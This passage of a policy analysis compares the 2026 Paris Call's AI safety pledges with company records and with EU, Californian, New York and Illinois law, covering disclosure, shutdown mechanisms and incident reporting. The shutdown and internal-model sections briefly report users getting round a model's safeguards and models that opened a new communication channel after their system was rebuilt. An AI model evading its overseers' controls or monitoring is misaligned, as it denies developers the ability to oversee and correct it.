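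There is less evidence that naming a responsible person helps companies keep their promises. Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies whose framework clearly described a dedicated executive for the job. It also had the highest governance score and was open about its lapses in 2024. But that is only one company, and it withdrew its promise to pause despite having such an officer.

Public scoring has had modest effects. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for the first time, giving the public new information. Five answered again in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part earlier, did not, and its overall grade fell from D to F. A bad grade seems to matter most to companies that already care about their reputation for safety.

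All of this is correlation among a handful of companies. The features also overlap. The Seoul framework had both a deadline and a visible product, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

### The Paris promises, one by one

No promise in the text published by the Government of the Netherlands has a deadline or a named person or body responsible for carrying it out, and the signatories did not arrange for anyone to score them. Readers can judge the promises only by whether they lead to something outsiders can check and by how companies treated similar promises before.

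| Promise in the Paris Call | What an outsider could check | Nearest earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | A report on each model | All sixteen White House signatories described capabilities; OpenAI lost marks on limitations |
| Developers support independent evaluation | Whether evaluators confirm their access | By mid-2026 almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests |
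| Developers have mechanisms to shut models down | Very little, unless the company describes them | Protection of model weights, which is equally hidden, scored 17% |
| Developers work on a clear governance structure | A document that says who is responsible | Eight of twelve frameworks scored zero for an executive risk officer |
| All signatories build a common evaluation framework | Whether it appears | Seoul ministers planned shared thresholds, but the next summit's declaration had none |
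| All publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, with a shared repository | Whether the repository exists and who contributes | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google filed reports under a similar G7 scheme; Meta, xAI and Mistral did not |
| All comply with recognised safety standards | Compliance, once an authority has recognised a standard | No close precedent |
| All share information about incidents | Little, because reports can stay private | Two of sixteen companies showed that they shared safety information with a government |
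| Governments offer channels for whistleblowers | Whether each government has opened one | No precedent in the earlier texts |

Companies are most likely to keep the promise to disclose capabilities, since they already do so. Disclosure of known risks is less certain, and because there is no deadline, the Gemini dispute could easily happen again.

The shutdown promise is the most original in the Call and one of the hardest to check. OpenAI has described its mechanism in detail, but if another signatory said nothing, outsiders would not know whether it had one. Public scoring might help. A group such as SaferAI could ask each developer when it last tested its mechanism and how long the model took to stop, then publish the answers and the names of those that declined.

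Companies' record on independent evaluation has been poor but is improving. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use. It has since given evaluators access much earlier, though it will take about a year to see whether this continues.

A company can hardly break the promise on governance, because it can be "working on" a structure indefinitely. Developers made no firm promise to protect internal researchers. By June 2026, only two of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy.

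The promise to share information about incidents has a similar weakness to the one on shutdown. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to exchange information on weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum reported in February 2026 that they had done so, but did not say which companies had shared what. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Weeks later it publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so a company may report an incident without a rule, but it may also choose not to.

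The common framework and the repository are both easy to check, but all signatories share responsibility for them, so each can wait for the others to act. The G7 scheme is an encouraging comparison because three of the largest developers completed its fixed questionnaire, and its host, the OECD, published the answers. The Paris repository so far has no fixed questionnaire or host.

Governments could fix some of this without renegotiating the text. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each promise and what they changed because of it. The first Paris signatories would publish theirs in May 2027.

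### Do pledges prepare the way for law?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can argue that pledges led fairly directly to legislation. Anthropic wrote a framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months, and the Seoul signatories promised to do the same. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks from frontier developers. Anthropic considers this a success of its policy, and Williams and Freund agree that the new rules built on the companies' documents. Legislators could see what a framework looked like, and companies that had already published one could hardly argue that doing so was impossible.

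Opponents answer that pledges make the absence of law look tolerable. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told The American Bazaar that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and keep lobbying against binding safety standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) added that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

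The first argument has better evidence, because the new laws require the same kind of document that the companies pioneered. Companies did lobby against strict rules, but they would probably have done so whether or not they had signed a pledge. The White House commitments are also hard to blame for the slow pace in Washington, because the political mood had turned against regulation for other reasons.

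A law that enforces a company's own pledge can keep the pledge's weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. That makes a vague framework safer for the company than a precise one. Companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European rules approached, while four of the leading developers weakened their promises to pause. Regulators who want firm limits may have to set those limits themselves.

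## What does the Paris Call add to laws already in force?

When companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, almost no law anywhere dealt with frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. The Act entered into force in August 2024, about ten weeks after the Seoul commitments. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models did not yet apply when governments signed the 2025 Paris declaration. The Paris Call is the first of the four texts to appear when regulators could already fine developers over some of the subjects it covers.

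### The European rules

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI's main models are far above that threshold, and Mistral AI's largest are probably above it too. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them fail, and must assess and reduce their systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against theft.

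These duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

The Act states the duties in general terms, and a code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they obey the Act, and others have to show this in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

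The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Sixteen months before they signed the Paris sentence about loss of control, OpenAI and Mistral AI had therefore already accepted that they must assess that risk.

The code is also firmer than the Call in other ways. The code's signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept and promise not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. They must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. They have two days to make a first report on an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for other incidents.

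### Three American states

California was the first American state with a law of this kind. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it.

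New York and Illinois have copied most of this. The three laws have the same definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". But to qualify, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses of over $1 billion.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
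| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers specific to frontier AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

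New York's law was originally much stricter. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, reports that in March 2026 legislators removed yearly audits, protection for employees who report dangers, and a ban on deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. None of the three states now forbids a company to release a dangerous model if it has published the required documents and followed its own framework.

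Illinois restored the audit in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, so a developer with a lenient framework could pass easily.

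The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that stands to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from a model would hardly delay its release to avoid a $1 million fine. The publicity from a state attorney general's lawsuit would probably worry the developer more.

### The unpublished federal framework

The federal government has no comparable law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system of government review. ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) explains that companies may let officials examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before a planned public release. The order followed worries about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

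Federal agencies had until 1 August to write the framework for these reviews, and officials said they had met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would start to use it. Some details came out after a meeting with technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that cheaper open models would be exempt.

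In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished. A coalition of groups from the left and the right demanded its release. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had given big companies a preview but largely left out developers of open-source models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft may take part in federal reviews. If those reviews are thorough, they may do more for safety than anything the companies promised in Paris, but outsiders can't compare the reviews with the Call.

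### The Call's promises beside the law

OpenAI has to follow both the European and Californian rules. Mistral AI is subject to the AI Act but may fall outside the main Californian duties, depending on its revenue and the computing power used to train its models. The table compares the Call's main promises, in the wording published by the Government of the Netherlands, with the law as it stood in November 2026.

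| Promise in the Paris Call | European rules, including the code | Californian law | What the Call adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Detailed reports, mainly to the regulator | Public report no later than release | Little for released models; arguably covers unreleased ones |
| Support independent evaluation, with conditions | Required, with two exceptions | Company must state how far outsiders took part | Nothing beyond the code; slightly more than California |
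| Have mechanisms to shut models down | No explicit duty for general-purpose models | No duty | A new promise |
| Work on clear internal governance | Clear responsibilities and enough resources | Framework must describe governance, and the company must follow it | Independent oversight, but only as something to work on |
| Share information on incidents | Reports to the regulator | Reports to the state | Early warnings, and sharing between companies |
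| Publish findings in a standard format | No shared public repository | Summaries in each company's own report | A new promise |
| Governments offer channels for whistleblowers | EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act | Protects staff who work on the most serious risks | Most in countries without such protection |

California's disclosure rule would have helped settle the dispute over the late model card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to others, and the report is due by then. The law exempts releases meant mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so Google might still have argued that an experimental release qualified, but with millions of users it would have struggled to win that argument.

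On whistleblowers, the Californian law partly fills a gap in the Call. It bars companies from punishing employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously and give them monthly updates on their reports. But the law does not list foreign governments as protected recipients, so an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco would be safer writing to the attorney general than using a channel that France had opened under the Call.

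### Shutting down a model

The Call's clearest addition to the law is its provision that developers be able to stop a frontier model during training or internal use. No law in force in November 2026 clearly required this.

California nearly had such a rule two years earlier. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a very large model. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then wrote the law California has now, which has no shutdown requirement.

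The AI Act requires a stop button or something similar for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That duty does not apply yet, and it concerns particular uses of AI, not the general-purpose models behind them. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power covers what companies sell in Europe, so it would do little to stop a training run in Texas that had gone wrong.

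Governments can also use laws that have nothing to do with AI safety. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after users reportedly got round their safeguards. According to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime*, Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks. The order shows that a government can force a company to withdraw a model quickly. It did not test whether Anthropic could stop a model misbehaving inside the company, which is the harder problem and the one the Paris promise covers.

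Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an imminent or catastrophic emergency, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If it passed, it would turn much of the Paris promise into law for American companies, including those that did not sign.

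A company can make its own shutdown promise enforceable without waiting for Congress by putting it in the framework it publishes. In California, a large developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty. If OpenAI wrote into its framework that it could stop any research job within 35 seconds, and then let the mechanism stop working, the attorney general could sue. But OpenAI could later remove the sentence, because the law lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

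### Models used only inside a company

The laws cover unreleased models less completely. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Signatories to the code of practice are also expected to assess risks during development, but only for models intended for the European market. A research prototype that nobody intends to sell, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, may never come under the Act.

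California goes further here by requiring a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the people and systems overseeing it. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows a different schedule only if the regulator agrees. Both states keep these summaries confidential.

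The duty to report incidents is much narrower than it sounds. Under the Californian law, as reproduced by AGORA, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm on the scale of the law's definition of catastrophic risk;
- loss of control that leads to death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer in order to escape its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

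Anthropic's Mythos 5 case probably meets none of these. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no sign that the model had hidden its actions. The OpenAI case is closer to the fourth category, because the models found a new way to communicate after the security team had rebuilt their system. Whether that counts as deception is debatable. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot look up whether OpenAI filed one. The state will publish anonymous totals once a year, starting in 2027.

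The Paris Call is broader, since it mentions "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, which would cover both cases. But the signatories only recognised the value of sharing such information, so in California, companies can still lawfully keep private the incidents most likely to give early warning of something worse.

In September 2026, the sponsors of the three state laws wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They asked the laboratories to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development that outsiders could verify, to supplement government action, not replace it. The Call contains no such agreement.

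### "Strict compliance" with national standards

All signatories of the Call commit to "ensure strict compliance" with "rigorous" safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. What this adds to existing law depends on the standard.

The Paris Call adds almost nothing where a standard is already binding. OpenAI must obey Californian law whether or not it promised to in Paris. Breaking the law might embarrass a company more if it had promised to comply, and governments that signed might feel more pressure to enforce their own rules, since they also committed to "ensure" compliance.

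The clause adds to existing law where an authority has recognised a standard without making it compulsory. If a French authority formally recognised the European code of practice, for example, Mistral AI could still legally leave the code if it found another way to comply with the AI Act. But leaving would break the promise it made in Paris to follow the code strictly. The phrase "across the model lifecycle" would also support applying the code to unreleased models, which the Act may not cover.

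A developer could avoid the commitment by denying that a standard is "rigorous" or that the authority behind it is "competent" for its models. Read literally, the word "national" also excludes the European Commission and the three American states, the authorities behind nearly all the rules described here. The signatories included France, Finland and the Netherlands, so they can hardly have meant to leave out EU standards, but a lawyer could argue that the wording does.

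In the United States, the national authorities are federal, and they have issued mostly voluntary guidance, the best known being the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. On a generous reading, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have now promised to comply strictly with it. But the framework recommends ways of managing risk and sets no limits, so it is unclear what strict compliance would involve. If the secret review framework counts as a standard, the companies have also promised to follow rules that, at last report, had not been published, and outsiders could not tell whether they had kept that promise.

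Where no standard exists, a company has nothing to comply with. The clause does not oblige any government to set or recognise one, so a state could sign the Call and do nothing without breaching this clause. The common framework that the signatories promised to build could supply a standard, but only after a national authority had adopted it.

The Paris Call could also acquire some legal weight in the American states. All three laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A completed Paris framework might count as an international standard. A developer would then have to explain how it approached the Paris methods, and would have to follow them if it said that it did.

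### Can a broken promise have legal consequences?

The Call carries no penalty, and a member of the public could not sue a company merely for breaking it. But laws against misleading people sometimes apply to voluntary promises.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It generally has to show that a company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that it mattered to their choices. The FTC has often applied this rule to companies that broke their own privacy promises. It obtained an order against Facebook for this in 2012, and in 2019 the company paid $5 billion for violating the order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so large penalties typically come only after a company violates an order.

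The FTC would find it difficult to bring a case over the Paris Call, since few people choose a chatbot because its maker signed the declaration. It would have a stronger case if a company advertised to customers a shutdown mechanism that did not exist.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct that it has advertised itself as following. The promise must be "not aspirational but … firm" and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect what an average consumer buys. Most of the Call would fail this test. Developers will support evaluation only "where appropriate", and they are only "working on" their governance. The shutdown promise is firm, and an inspector with access could verify it, but a court would first have to accept that a diplomatic declaration is a code of conduct. The directive also protects only consumers,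 not the businesses that buy much of the AI industry's output.

The American state laws fit better, because nobody has to show that a consumer relied on the promise. In California, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If a large developer announced that its shutdown mechanism covered every training run, knowing that it did not, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million. A reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt. A company that signed the Call and intended to build a shutdown mechanism but never did would probably not be liable, as long as it did not claim to have one.

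Investors may also have a claim. Microsoft is publicly traded, and securities law forbids a listed company to mislead shareholders about something important to its value. A false statement about safety could count as important if a costly accident followed.

All these routes punish false statements more readily than broken promises, which gives companies a reason to say less. A developer that describes its mechanism in detail, as OpenAI has done, takes on more legal risk than one that signs the Call and never mentions it again.

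### Who is bound without signing?

Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not sign the Call, but the AI Act applies to any company that offers a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice does not exempt it. If they train models above its computing threshold, the Californian law also covers Google, Meta and Amazon, whose revenue is many times the minimum, and probably xAI. On most subjects, these companies have legal duties stricter than the promises they declined to make in Paris. The main exception is shutdown, where they have made no such promise and the law does not clearly impose a duty.

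Existing laws are harder to apply to Chinese developers. Those that offer their strongest models in Europe fall under the AI Act and have to appoint a representative there, but the Commission has little power over a company without European staff or assets. It has even less over copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. California's law has no explicit territorial limit, but Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume state laws don't apply outside California.

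Neither the Call nor these laws bind a Chinese company that serves only customers in China. China has its own rules for generative AI services, which deal mainly with content shown to the public. Whoever the developer is, the AI Act excludes military and national security uses, and the American state laws exclude risks from lawful federal government activity.

The small developers Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Sakana AI also signed the Call, but they probably train no model large enough to trigger the heaviest legal duties in Europe or the American states. The civil penalties in California's law apply only to large developers, so even a company that passed the law's computing threshold would face none until its revenue passed $500 million.

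Congress may override the state laws, as the White House has urged. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would replace them with one national standard that includes risk management and audits. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the American signatories of the Call would still have their Paris commitments, while Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI would be left with their Seoul commitments and whatever rules the EU could enforce.
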